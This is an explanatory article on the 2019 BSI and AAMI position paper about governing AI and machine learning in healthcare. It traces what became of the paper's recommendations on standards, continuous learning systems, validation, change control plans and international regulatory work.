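# The 2019 BSI and AAMI position paper on AI and machine learning in healthcare

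## What is the position paper, and why did two standards bodies write it?

*The emergence of artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms in healthcare*, by Amy Rowley, Rob Turpin and Sara Walton, is a 13-page position paper on how to govern medical software that learns from data. All three authors worked at the British Standards Institution (BSI), which published the paper in early 2019 with an American counterpart, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). They argued that makers of medical software already had standards to follow, meaning agreed documents that set out requirements or good practice, but that no standard covered the definition, development, deployment or maintenance of AI in healthcare. They made five recommendations for closing that gap, most of them plans for further work on standards.

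The AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, lists the paper under 7 January 2019. BSI's press release followed on 11 February, and the trade outlet Controls, Drives & Automation ran it that day as *BSI issues position paper on emergence of AI and machine learning algorithms* (2019).

Anyone searching for the paper may well find a second one instead, AAMI and BSI's *Machine Learning AI in Medical Devices* (2020), published in May 2020. AAMI (2020) announced that second paper under the headline "AAMI, BSI Position Paper Sets Machine Learning Agenda". The 2020 paper has seven recommendations, and Turpin is the only author who also worked on the 2019 paper.

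### The organisations behind it

BSI, founded in 1901, was the world's first national standards body. It represents the UK in the organisations that write international standards, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Over 95% of its standards work is international or European. AAMI, a non-profit association founded in 1967, is a main source of standards for the American medical device industry. It had about 7,000 members when the position paper came out in 2019.

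The UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), appears in the paper as a supporter. Its role was probably larger, and the idea did not come from the standards bodies alone. In the press release that Controls, Drives & Automation carried, Mark Birse, a manager in the agency's device safety group, said MHRA was pleased "to be able to initiate this important work".

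Experts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also took part. Rowley and colleagues write that both regulators shared an interest in seeing the recommendations implemented, which falls well short of an endorsement. AAMI and BSI added an explicit note to the 2020 paper that attendance by government staff did not amount to approval, and the same caution seems right for the first paper.

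MHRA and FDA now both belong to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which describes itself as a voluntary group of regulators working to bring their rules closer together (IMDRF, 2023). It had ten members in 2024, among them China, Japan, Brazil and the European Union. The forum cannot compel anyone to adopt its documents. According to FDA's *International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)* (2024), members adopt them where appropriate and sometimes adapt them to their own law. The 2019 paper used one such document, the *Essential Principles of Safety and Performance*, as a reference point for what any device should achieve.

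### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

BSI (2026) calls standards "voluntary, practical tools", and nobody has to follow one merely because BSI or AAMI published it. Standards get their force from how regulators use them, and the paper mentions two mechanisms, one American and one European.

In the United States, FDA can "recognise" all or part of a standard. A manufacturer may then declare that its device conforms to the recognised text, and use that declaration to meet the matching legal requirements, including those for getting a device onto the market. FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) explains which standards qualify. FDA wants them to come from a process that is open to interested parties, is not dominated by any single interest, follows fair procedures, allows appeals and ends in general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.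 Using a recognised standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer can still rely on an unrecognised one.

The European route is called harmonisation. The European Commission asks the European standards committees to write or revise a standard in support of a particular law. The Commission then assesses the result with them and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, authorities must presume that a device conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) restates this rule, known as the presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, so if a standard doesn't address software that changes itself, conforming to it proves nothing on that point.

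A regulator can go further and write a standard into law. FDA did so on 2 February 2026, when new rules on manufacturers' quality systems took effect. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the rules incorporate the 2016 edition of the international standard ISO 13485 by reference, so American manufacturers must now follow a standard that had been voluntary. If ISO revises the standard, FDA will consider whether to amend its regulation, which would require formal rulemaking. This is awkward for any technology that changes faster than the regulation can be amended.

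### The standards the paper starts from

ISO 13485 applies to the manufacturer as an organisation and requires it to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, producing and servicing devices so that they are consistently safe for their purpose. Rowley and colleagues cite it as the standard that governs how a manufacturer carries out and records validation. In the device industry, validation means showing that a product meets its intended use and its users' needs; data scientists use the word differently. ISO reviewed the 2016 edition in 2025 and left it in force.

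ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify a device's hazards, estimate, evaluate and control the resulting risks, and check that the controls work for as long as the device is in use. The standard does not set a level of acceptable risk. Manufacturers must set their own objective criteria, because what is acceptable depends on the device and its use (ISO, 2019). This process is general enough to cover AI in principle, but developers lack guidance on specifics, such as which hazards to look for in a model trained on patient records. The 2019 BSI and AAMI position paper briefly mentions that someone might write a supplement to ISO 14971 with this guidance.

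IEC 62304 sets out the processes for developing and maintaining medical software, whether the software is part of a physical device or is a device in its own right. (The second case is known as software as a medical device; a program that reads scans on an ordinary hospital computer is an example.) It also requires manufacturers to manage risk using ISO 14971. It does not cover validation and final release of the product, even when the product consists entirely of software (IEC, 2006). The standard therefore does not address how to validate a system that keeps learning, which was the main concern of the experts BSI and AAMI consulted.

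The three standards do not have equal legal standing in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021), as amended to April 2025, lists the European versions of ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 as harmonised standards, but not IEC 62304. The Johner Institute, which publishes guidance on medical software regulation, reported in July 2026 that IEC 62304 was still not harmonised, but treats it as the state of the art.

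### Locked models and systems that keep learning

All of these standards were developed for software that stays the same until somebody changes it. Rowley and colleagues focused on AI that may change without such intervention, especially "continuous learning systems", which they describe only briefly, as able to change their output over time in response to new data. The 2020 paper gives fuller definitions.

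In the position paper, AAMI and BSI first set aside rules-based systems, which apply fixed rules to reach predictable decisions. Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data, and they differ in whether they keep changing after training. A locked model's algorithm and outputs stay the same until someone intervenes, usually to release a new version. A continuous learning system, also called adaptive, goes on using the data it receives in service. When that data indicates a possible improvement, the system automatically changes its algorithm, and its outputs change as a result.

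Suppose a program marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. With a locked model, the same image will get the same marks in January and June unless the manufacturer ships an update in between. With a continuous learning system, the marks may change without anyone deciding that they should. By June, the manufacturer's validation from January would apply to a version of the program that no longer exists.

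AAMI and BSI acknowledge that, in practice, there are several levels of control over change rather than a clean split between locked and adaptive systems. If a company retrains a locked model every week and releases each version after a cursory check, the product is close to adaptive, even if the company calls it locked.

### How the authors reached their conclusions

BSI and AAMI began the project by reviewing earlier workshops, surveys and conversations that BSI, MHRA and others had held on AI in healthcare. They then compiled what the paper calls a brief overview of published standards. They also surveyed the people due to attend their own workshops, asking how AI differs from other software and where knowledge was lacking.

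The first workshop took place in London in September 2018. Regulators, healthcare professionals, businesses and innovators identified the challenges that AI brings and compared them with existing rules and standards. At a second workshop, in Washington that October, participants examined the gaps in more detail, especially the lack of agreed terms and categories. They also mapped standards to the IMDRF principles and discussed what to do first. BSI and AAMI also consulted a selection of AI companies, policymakers and practitioners to shape and check the recommendations.

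This is a sensible way to find out what informed people worry about and where they agree. It can't show how often AI devices fail or whether they harm patients more than ordinary software does, and the paper gives no figures on either. Even the breadth of the agreement is hard to judge, because Rowley and colleagues do not name the participants, count them or print the survey results, though they offer the materials on request. (The 2020 paper lists 31 workshop participants by name, nearly all with their employers.) The account of who attended also doesn't mention patients, even though Rowley and colleagues see standards as representing a consensus of industry, regulators and the public interest.

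The position paper's scope excludes ethical approval and governance of research, rules on access to data, and the professional conduct of clinicians, because participants in London knew of other work already under way on these subjects. The paper still touches on the last two. It calls for developers to have access to suitable datasets, which depends on the rules about data, and for clinicians to remain accountable for their decisions, which is a matter of professional conduct.

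### An interested party's case for standards

According to its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*, BSI funds its national role by selling standards and by providing related training, certification and advice. Its revenue that year was £748.9 million. It has certified nearly 5,000 organisations to ISO 13485, and it describes itself as the leading "notified body" for medical devices, meaning an organisation that certifies manufacturers' compliance with EU device law. BSI could therefore sell a new standard for medical AI and later audit organisations against it. It has no shareholders and puts its profits back into its work, which reduces its commercial interest but doesn't remove it. AAMI has less at stake in certification, but producing standards is a large part of its purpose.

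The two bodies' interest shows most clearly in the project's three stated objectives, one of which was to introduce a phased programme of standardisation run by BSI and AAMI. Workshop participants who start from that objective are unlikely to conclude that the existing standards are enough, or that regulators should write the guidance themselves, and the paper never compares new standards with those alternatives.

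BSI and AAMI's case for standards is still fair. Developers need to know early what regulators will ask of them, and many companies new to healthcare do not. Standards turn broad legal duties into working specifications. Because several countries accept the same international standards, a company can reuse much of its evidence from one country to the next. The paper doesn't fully bring out how the law strengthens this argument. Where regulators are used to accepting conformity with a standard as evidence of compliance, a developer whose product isn't covered by any standard lacks the usual way to show that it complies.

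The position paper says that standardisation can help address the challenges of a new technology quickly, but it admits a few pages later that traditional standards processes could struggle to keep up with AI. The history of IEC 62304 supports that admission. In 2019 the paper noted that a new edition was in development, with its scope widened to cover all health software. By early 2022 that draft was listed as "withdrawn". Work resumed, and a new draft in 2025 drew just under 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group was preparing another draft and that the second edition might not appear until 2029.

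## What gaps did the paper find in the rules for AI that keeps learning?

Device law, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 already applied to medical AI when Rowley and colleagues wrote that no standards covered the definition, development, deployment and maintenance of AI in healthcare. They meant that the existing documents did not deal with the features that set AI apart. They listed three of these as new challenges: the autonomy of AI technologies, the ability of continuous learning systems to change their output in response to new data, and the problem of explaining how a system reached its output.

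The paper gives each of the three challenges a single line and doesn't explain which part of the existing rules each one disrupts. That matters because some of the challenges are newer than others.

### What ordinary regulation assumes

Rules for diagnostic software mostly rely on a trained person reading the output before anything happens to the patient. Autonomous AI acts without that review, and the workshop participants worried that it might provide "unsupervised patient care". Medical devices acted autonomously before machine learning, and implanted defibrillators have delivered shocks without a doctor's approval for decades. A device that acts alone on patterns that no engineer specified is a harder case.

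Outputs that change over time break a more basic assumption, that the product in use is the one the regulator assessed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the American system as evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely unchanged. Carvalho's *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) points out that a device that changes itself no longer matches the approved version. More testing before approval can't fix this mismatch.

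The third assumption is that when software goes wrong, an engineer can trace the fault and correct it. Rowley and colleagues distinguish specification errors, where software responds in a way nobody foresaw, from implementation errors, where it responds wrongly to accurate data. The distinction is less clear for a trained model, because nobody specified its response to each input. They want explanations more to build trust than to trace faults, and write that developers must clearly explain how a system reaches its output if professionals are to have confidence in it. This is hard to do for a deep neural network, and they don't consider whether good clinical evidence could stand in for an explanation, as it does for drugs whose mechanism is unknown.

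### Training data and chained errors

The workshops also covered training data, which needs enough variety to avoid building bias or error into the outputs. Two systems trained on the same data for the same problem may give different outputs without either being wrong, so a regulator can't simply compare a new product's outputs with an older product's. Someone has to define how much variation is acceptable, but the paper doesn't specify who.

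The problem gets worse when several algorithms work together, because a small discrepancy in the input can become a larger error in the final output. Rowley and colleagues give no example, but suppose one program measures a round tumour's diameter on a scan, a second calculates its volume, and a third uses the volume to suggest a dose. If the first program overestimates the diameter by 5%, the volume comes out about 16% too large, because volume grows with the cube of the diameter. Each program might pass its own test, and the hospital would see only the wrong dose. The authors call for more investigation of how data can fail, and suggest looking at how clinical trials combine data.

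### Automation bias and liability

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when their own judgement should have led them to a different decision. Participants in both workshops thought it critical to manage how people work with AI and settle who is accountable for it, especially in the early stages of deployment. They wanted agreement on who would be liable for an error, but the paper proposes no rule for this.

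The paper insists that clinicians, and in some situations service managers, remain accountable for their decisions, and that device regulation stay separate from the regulation of professional practice. It doesn't resolve a tension in this position. If automation bias is real, a clinician's review is a weaker safeguard than it looks, and weaker still when the clinician can't tell how the system reached its answer. Continuous learning complicates liability further, because when a hospital's own data has altered the product, the manufacturer can fairly say it never released the version that made the mistake.

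### Why one approval test is not enough

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A manufacturer tests a detector on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a disease and 800 are healthy. Version 1 flags 90% of the sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy ones (its specificity). The detector keeps learning in use, and after six months the manufacturer repeats the test on a similar group.

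| | Version 1 | After learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Missed cases (of 200 sick) | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms (of 800 healthy) | 80 | 40 |
| Accuracy (all 1,000) | 90% | 92% |

Accuracy has gone up even though the number of missed cases has doubled. Overall accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity by the proportions of sick and healthy patients: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 95% = 92%. With four healthy patients for every sick one, a five-point gain in specificity outweighs a ten-point loss in sensitivity. The same changes would raise accuracy in any group where fewer than a third of the patients are sick, which includes nearly every screening programme.

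The doctors using the detector might well believe that it had improved, because the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 69% (180 of 260) to 80% (160 of 200) after learning. A false alarm is discovered quickly because somebody follows it up and finds nothing, while a missed case may surface months later or at a different hospital. A system that learns from its users' corrections would therefore receive plenty of data on false alarms and little on misses, so a drift toward fewer false alarms and more misses is plausible. For a mild disease with a risky follow-up test, that trade-off might even be a good one, but somebody should choose it deliberately.

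Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) reported a similar but more extreme case in *AEGIS*, where they tested a monitoring system for medical AI. They retrained a sepsis prediction model on a large batch of deliberately corrupted records. Its sensitivity fell from 82% to 43%, and its specificity rose from 86% to almost 100%. The area under the ROC curve, which summarizes how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, fell only from 0.919 to 0.912. A summary score can therefore stay high while sensitivity, the figure that matters most to sick patients, falls sharply, though a test with artificial corruption can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

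Rowley and colleagues list continuous performance monitoring as an issue for AI's lifecycle, and ask whether existing incident-reporting systems are fit for purpose. The American system isn't fit for detecting slow deterioration, because a gradual decline in performance doesn't count as an adverse event and nobody has to report it. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events involving AI devices between 2010 and 2023, which found FDA's surveillance insufficient for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness.

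One alternative is to watch the incoming data for signs that the patients have changed. Afdideh and colleagues tested this on records from two hospitals. At their preset threshold, the method raised no false alarms and detected every switch between hospitals once batches reached 500 patients. It was less reliable with smaller batches, which is a drawback for a small clinic. It also can't detect a change in how symptoms relate to the disease. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA was still asking the public in September 2025 how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

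### Does a system that must stop at each version still learn continuously?

One of the two remedies suggested at the workshops was conditional licensing for newly deployed technologies. The paper doesn't elaborate, but presumably a regulator would allow a product onto the market under certain conditions, such as use in a limited setting and continued reporting of results. It would then loosen the conditions or withdraw permission as evidence came in. For the hypothetical detector, the manufacturer would have to submit the second set of test results, and the regulator would see the extra missed cases.

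The other remedy was to clearly declare each new version of a continuous learning system, which the paper equates with "locking down". The effect on learning depends on what a declaration involves. If the system updates itself, assigns a version number and logs the change, it still learns continuously, but patients are no safer because nobody has checked the new version. If somebody must test and approve each version before release, patients are safer, but the model they encounter is locked under AAMI and BSI's 2020 definition, and the manufacturer is just retraining it often.

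An automatic test that blocks bad updates would be a compromise, but it would catch only the problems it checks for. A test of accuracy alone would have let the detector's update through.

The perspective article *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* uses "adaptive" both for systems that update in near real time and for those that are retrained periodically under controlled release. That usage is reasonable, but readers can easily conclude that regulators have accepted continuous learning when they have accepted only periodic retraining.

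China has taken the strictest approach. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the country's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use and requires the algorithm to give identical results for identical inputs. A change to the algorithm normally needs a new submission. Retraining on new data needs one only if performance shows a statistically significant difference from the last registered version. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle it internally.

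The same update could count as minor or major under a rule like that, depending on which performance measure the manufacturer compared. If the detector's two tests used separate groups of patients, the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would be statistically significant by the usual standard, but the rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% would not.

Locked models have problems too, because they gradually lose accuracy as patient populations, clinical practice and measuring equipment change. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, argue that adaptive systems can compensate for such shifts. In Europe, however, an update may trigger a new assessment of the whole device, and they report that the expense often leads manufacturers to sell a static model instead.

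Locking a generative AI model doesn't guarantee stable output, because the locked model can still answer the same question differently on different occasions. FDA acknowledged a related difficulty in an August 2026 discussion paper, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency wrote that its methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. It raised the possibility of assessing these devices somewhat as clinicians are assessed, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic.

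### Approving changes in advance

FDA gave the main regulatory response to these gaps in April 2019, three months after the BSI and AAMI paper. In a discussion paper on AI-based software, it introduced the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in 2022, for devices of all kinds. FDA issued final guidance on the plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024 and, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, reissued it on 18 August 2025.

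FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, covers the methods for developing, validating and implementing those changes. In the slides *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (2024), Paulsen, an FDA official, breaks the protocol down into managing data, retraining, evaluating performance against criteria fixed beforehand, and releasing updates. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

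Healthcare Dive, a trade outlet, described FDA's examples of the limits. A manufacturer of intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable could retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity did not fall. The invented detector would fail that condition. The manufacturer could not use the plan to make the software predict instability, since that would be a new function. The maker of a program that helps family doctors assess skin lesions could add support for more types of camera, but would need a new application for a version that patients use themselves.

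Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs, has gone through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, no patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and performance in subgroups could not fall. This update to a locked model is close to the 2018 workshops' proposal to declare each version and agree the tests in advance.

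The guidance does allow some learning in use, because a plan may provide for automatic changes and for changes that differ from one hospital to another. Paulsen's slides list what FDA would probably ask about an adaptive algorithm, including how specific the planned changes could be, what boundaries would contain automatic updates, and how the labelling would be kept current. Specificity is the main difficulty, because a plan has to name its changes, whereas the appeal of continuous learning is that the system may find improvements nobody anticipated. Freyer and colleagues make the same objection to the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to add change control plans to EU device law. They welcome the plans but say that such plans cannot accommodate open-ended adaptation.

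### How many manufacturers use the plans?

Very few FDA-authorised AI devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA's databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 of 794, or 5.4%, had a plan. The first dated from the third quarter of 2023.

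*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) also reports what public information showed about the plans: 90% had a list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. A missing item may only be absent from the published summary, and FDA may well have seen it, but as far as an outsider could tell, more than a quarter of the plans lacked at least one of the four. Where there was a notification plan, the usual method (70%) was to change the labelling or instructions, which a busy clinician could easily miss. Only a third used a notice in the software itself.

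Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. That may be right, but their count doesn't show whether manufacturers without a plan found the process too hard or had no changes to plan. Uptake was probably also low partly because only a draft of the AI guidance existed for most of the period. Carvalho counted 15 AI devices with a plan by the end of 2024. If the two counts are comparable, about 28 of the 43 came in 2025, so use is low but rising.

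Paulsen told an FDA advisory committee in November 2024 that the agency had not authorised any devices that learn continuously, according to Healthcare Dive. That still seems to be the case two years later. Afdideh and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report that the United States has authorised over 1,500 AI devices and that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation, though they don't name any exceptions. Regulators have mostly avoided the problem of continuously learning devices by keeping them off the market. European manufacturers often choose static models and China forbids learning in use, so it appears that no major regulator has yet allowed the kind of system that most worried participants in the 2018 workshops.

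### The finding on cyber security

The paper reported no gap in the rules on cyber security. Participants had initially raised it as a challenge, but the workshops did not discuss it in detail, on the grounds that existing regulations already dealt with it. There was general agreement that AI posed no known information-security challenges that other software did not.

This is now out of date. In 2025 AAMI published *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning-enabled medical devices* (CR515:2025). AAMI (2026) says that it wrote the document to fill gaps in the industry's guidance, and that the document covers threats at every stage from data collection to maintenance. FDA added it to its list of recognised standards, effective 19 February 2026.

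The word "known" makes the 2019 finding only slightly easier to defend, because by 2018 researchers had already shown that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a model misread it. The paper also contains most of the information needed to identify a second threat. It says that a continuous learning system changes its outputs in response to new data, and that small discrepancies in data can cause larger errors. Anyone who can tamper with the incoming data can therefore alter the device's behaviour without touching its code. Ordinary software has no real equivalent of this threat, and a locked model is exposed to it only during training.

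FDA's recognition does not settle how manufacturers should deal with these threats. CR515 is a "consensus report", a format AAMI uses for urgent topics because it is quicker to produce than a full standard. Eric Henry, a quality compliance adviser whom Arnett interviewed for the trade magazine 24×7, called the report's list of considerations valuable but said it doesn't make clear how they fit into manufacturers' existing development processes. He still expects firms to have to show that they have taken the report into account, because he has seen FDA reviewers copy text from supposedly optional standards into letters listing an application's faults. AAMI told Arnett that it had no immediate plans to turn the report into a full standard.

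## What did the paper recommend, and what became of each recommendation?

Most of the five recommendations committed BSI and AAMI only to planning new work on standards. For terminology and for validation, Rowley and colleagues promised that an expert group would develop "a scope and proposal". They intended to release an implementation plan for comment in early 2019 and carry it out during that year and beyond. Under the plan, BSI and AAMI would agree the task force's terms of reference, start mapping the existing standards, make a business case for each new standard, and identify the resources and expertise they needed.

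It would therefore be unfair to criticise the paper for the lack of a new standard by the end of 2019. Its later influence is harder to judge because many organisations were writing about medical AI in those years, and a document that matches its recommendations may not have been influenced by it.

### An international task force

Rowley and colleagues wanted a task force, led from the UK and the US, to decide which standards for healthcare AI to write and in what order. They thought the usual process for making an international standard might be too slow, and that a group of leading experts from industry and healthcare could produce something sooner that ISO and IEC could build on later. The list at the end of the paper says the task force would oversee "AI in healthcare", rather than work on standards. This is presumably careless shortening, since overseeing AI itself is a job for regulators.

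It is unclear whether BSI and AAMI ever formed the task force. The closest body on record is AAMI's AI committee, which has a counterpart at BSI. But a standards committee mainly drafts documents, while the task force would have set priorities for everyone.

### Mapping the existing standards

The next recommendation was to check existing standards against IMDRF's Essential Principles, which list what any device should achieve. Under one principle, for instance, manufacturers should manage risk throughout a device's life. Reviewers would compare this with ISO 14971 and decide whether that standard is enough for a model that retrains itself. If it isn't, someone would need to write a new one. Rowley and colleagues also suggested comparisons with the car and defence industries.

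AAMI and BSI recommended such a mapping again in their 2020 paper, which suggests they had not finished one by then. It is unclear whether they did later.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, did publish one, *Mapping of IMDRF essential principles to AI for health software* (2023). A focus group reviewed 19 sections of the principles and judged six relevant to health AI: general requirements, clinical evaluation, software, labelling, devices for lay users, and the performance of in vitro tests such as blood tests. The group found existing guidance for all but the last two.

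It also marked standards as existing for all six, but this doesn't show that those standards cover AI. The table doesn't name them, and a standard on labelling can exist without mentioning AI. The group also judged the section on devices with a diagnostic or measuring function to be irrelevant, which is odd because much medical AI is diagnostic.

The ITU mapping resembles the one that BSI and AAMI had in mind, but its reference list doesn't include their paper. It is also dated, because it is based on the 2018 edition of the principles and IMDRF issued a new one in 2024. In a September report on how far regulators follow its documents, IMDRF (2026) lists 11 authorities as having fully implemented the new edition and three (Canada, the UK and the US) as having partly implemented it. So the UK and the US, the two countries behind the 2019 project, are among those where a mapping to the principles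 would fit national rules least well.

### Shared terms and categories

The term "AI" covers several technologies, and Rowley and colleagues wanted a standard that would give health software makers and AI specialists a common language. The standard would also sort AI products into broad categories by criteria such as complexity, impact and clinical situation.

Some other industries classify products by autonomy alone, and the paper cites self-driving vehicles as an example. The workshop participants accepted that autonomy is closely linked to risk but didn't want it to be the only criterion. The paper barely argues the point, but they might be right. Judged by autonomy alone, a program that reschedules routine eye appointments without asking anyone would seem riskier than one that suggests a chemotherapy dose and leaves the decision to a doctor. But the scheduler is mostly harmless, and the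 dosing program can contribute to a death.

Rowley and colleagues also insisted that the categories stay independent of the risk classes in device law. A device's legal class determines how much scrutiny it gets, and a second scheme that classified the device differently would likely cause disputes. The categories would also cover unregulated software, which has no legal class.

Two documents now provide the kind of vocabulary the paper recommended. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines AI terms for every industry. It can't have resulted from the recommendation, because it came from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, whose work the 2019 paper mentions as already under way. Also in 2022, IMDRF published N67, which defines key terms for medical devices that use machine learning. To address the confusion over "validation", IMDRF advises people in the device field not to use the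 word for training and tuning a model.

These two vocabularies have not obviously merged. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), known as N93, takes its definition of validation from N67 and its definition of explainability from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It does not list ISO/IEC 22989 among its references. Device regulators and AI engineers may still be working from separate glossaries, which is the problem the recommendation was meant to solve.

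Nine of the 14 authorities in IMDRF's report, including the US, follow N67 in full. The UK marks it "not applicable", and the report gives no reason. Even full adoption doesn't guarantee consistent language. FDA has announced that it will replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all its official documents, according to *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*, a news item from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A company that sells in both the US and Europe will now encounter two official names for the same technology.

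There still seems to be no agreed scheme for categorising healthcare AI by complexity, impact and clinical situation. The closest item on IMDRF's list is a 2025 document on characterising medical software and its risks, which covers device software in general.

### Guidance on validation

Rowley and colleagues gave two reasons why validating AI needs new methods. Developers need datasets large and varied enough for the product's intended use. Someone also has to supervise a continuous learning system after release, because a wrong response to new data is harder to spot when the outputs keep changing anyway. The paper recommended guidance that includes worked examples, takes account of a product's level of risk, and also applies to AI that device law doesn't cover.

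Rowley and colleagues had hopes for a British pilot of synthetic data. MHRA and NHS Digital, which ran national data systems for the health service in England, were creating synthetic datasets that innovators might one day use to validate their products. Regulators now sound more cautious. In N93, IMDRF questions whether synthetic data can adequately stand in for human data in validation studies, and asks manufacturers to document how they made it and why it suits the purpose. Rowley and colleagues also named the collection and labelling of training data as a possible subject for a future standard. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) now specifies how to manage the data used to train, test or validate a device's model, though the overlap may be a coincidence.

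The closest match to the recommended guidance is BS 30440, a British standard that BSI published in 2023. Its authors describe it in an overview written shortly before publication. According to Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues (2023), in *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare*, the standard follows a product through five phases: inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. It sets 18 criteria, each with clauses that an auditor can check, and they extend to fairness and carbon emissions. ("Validation" is thus the name of both the whole framework and one phase of it, which adds another meaning to a word that already had too many.)

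A developer first compares its processes with the criteria, then closes the gaps and gathers evidence as it builds the product. An external auditor examines the evidence before the product can be certified. Hospitals can require certification from their suppliers, much as they might require conformity with the general quality standard ISO 9001.

BS 30440 fits the 2019 recommendation well in one respect, because it covers products that device law leaves out, such as software for planning hospital resources. Patients and members of the public also helped develop and review its criteria.

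The standard matches the recommendation less closely on continuous learning, the subject the recommendation singled out. Sujan and colleagues don't mention it in their overview, although the monitoring phase presumably bears on it. They acknowledge another gap, which is that the standard assumes a supplier either designed the model or can get the design information from whoever did. A company that builds its product on somebody else's large language model often can't get that information. It would then fail to comply unless it could design what Sujan and colleagues call an "assurance wrapper" around the model, and the standard doesn't yet address how to do that.

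This is a serious limitation for a standard published in 2023, just as developers were turning to such models. The overview also contains no evidence that certified products work better than others, though such evidence could hardly have existed before the standard came out.

It is unclear whether BS 30440 grew out of the 2019 paper. BSI traces the standard to a review at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, and to BSI's own parallel work. The 2019 project may have been part of that work, but Sujan and colleagues do not mention or cite the paper.

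### A communications plan

The last recommendation was for a plan to keep people informed through events, articles and joint studies, and to hear from policymakers, clinicians, businesses and patients about what they needed. It was partly promotional, because one aim was to educate people about the benefits of standardisation. The paper lists measuring those benefits as a future activity, but measuring them first would have been more convincing. BSI and AAMI kept consulting, as the 2020 paper and its workshops show, but it is unclear whether they followed a written plan.

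### The regulators' own working group

IMDRF's AI working group now does some of what Rowley and colleagues wanted from their task force. The group's web page, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*, lists officials from FDA and MHRA as its chairs. The group's participants include regulators from Kenya, Japan and Chile and manufacturers such as Medtronic and Siemens Healthineers. Neither BSI nor AAMI appears among them, and the group writes documents for regulators and manufacturers instead of setting priorities for standards bodies.

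Some of the same people worked on several of these projects. Pat Baird of Philips was an editor of the ITU mapping and belongs to the IMDRF group. IMDRF previously listed Russell Pearson of MHRA as a chair, and Sujan and colleagues thank a "Russel Pearson", probably the same person, for serving on the panel that developed BS 30440. Ideas may well have passed between the projects through these people without being cited.

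In 2025 IMDRF published ten principles of good machine learning practice, known as N88. They include keeping test data independent of training data, assessing how well clinicians and the AI perform as a team, and monitoring devices after release. Their immediate source was a text that US, UK and Canadian regulators issued in 2021, not the BSI and AAMI paper. Al-Faruque (2024), in *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators*, reported that the July 2024 text was identical to the 2021 one. Nine of the 14 authorities in IMDRF's report, this time including the UK, say they follow N88 in full, though principles this general are fairly easy to accept.

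N93, the draft framework of April 2026, is much more detailed. It divides a device's life into eight steps, from planning to withdrawal, and describes the risks that AI adds, including automation bias and clinicians gradually losing their own knowledge through over-reliance. It also addresses a practical part of the accountability question from 2018. The manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring a device in use but often depends on the hospital to collect the data, so IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider how to share the work and explain this to users. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and IMDRF states that it doesn't imply any convergence of national rules.

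IMDRF warns that generative, autonomous and adaptive models "may warrant additional considerations" and that the draft doesn't cover them comprehensively. Its advice on adaptive models is still fairly strict. Manufacturers should control and validate the data the device receives in use, guard against feedback loops in which a model's biased outputs shape its later inputs, and verify that updates are safe before implementing them. If a person has to verify them, this comes close to the 2018 workshops' proposal to lock down each version.

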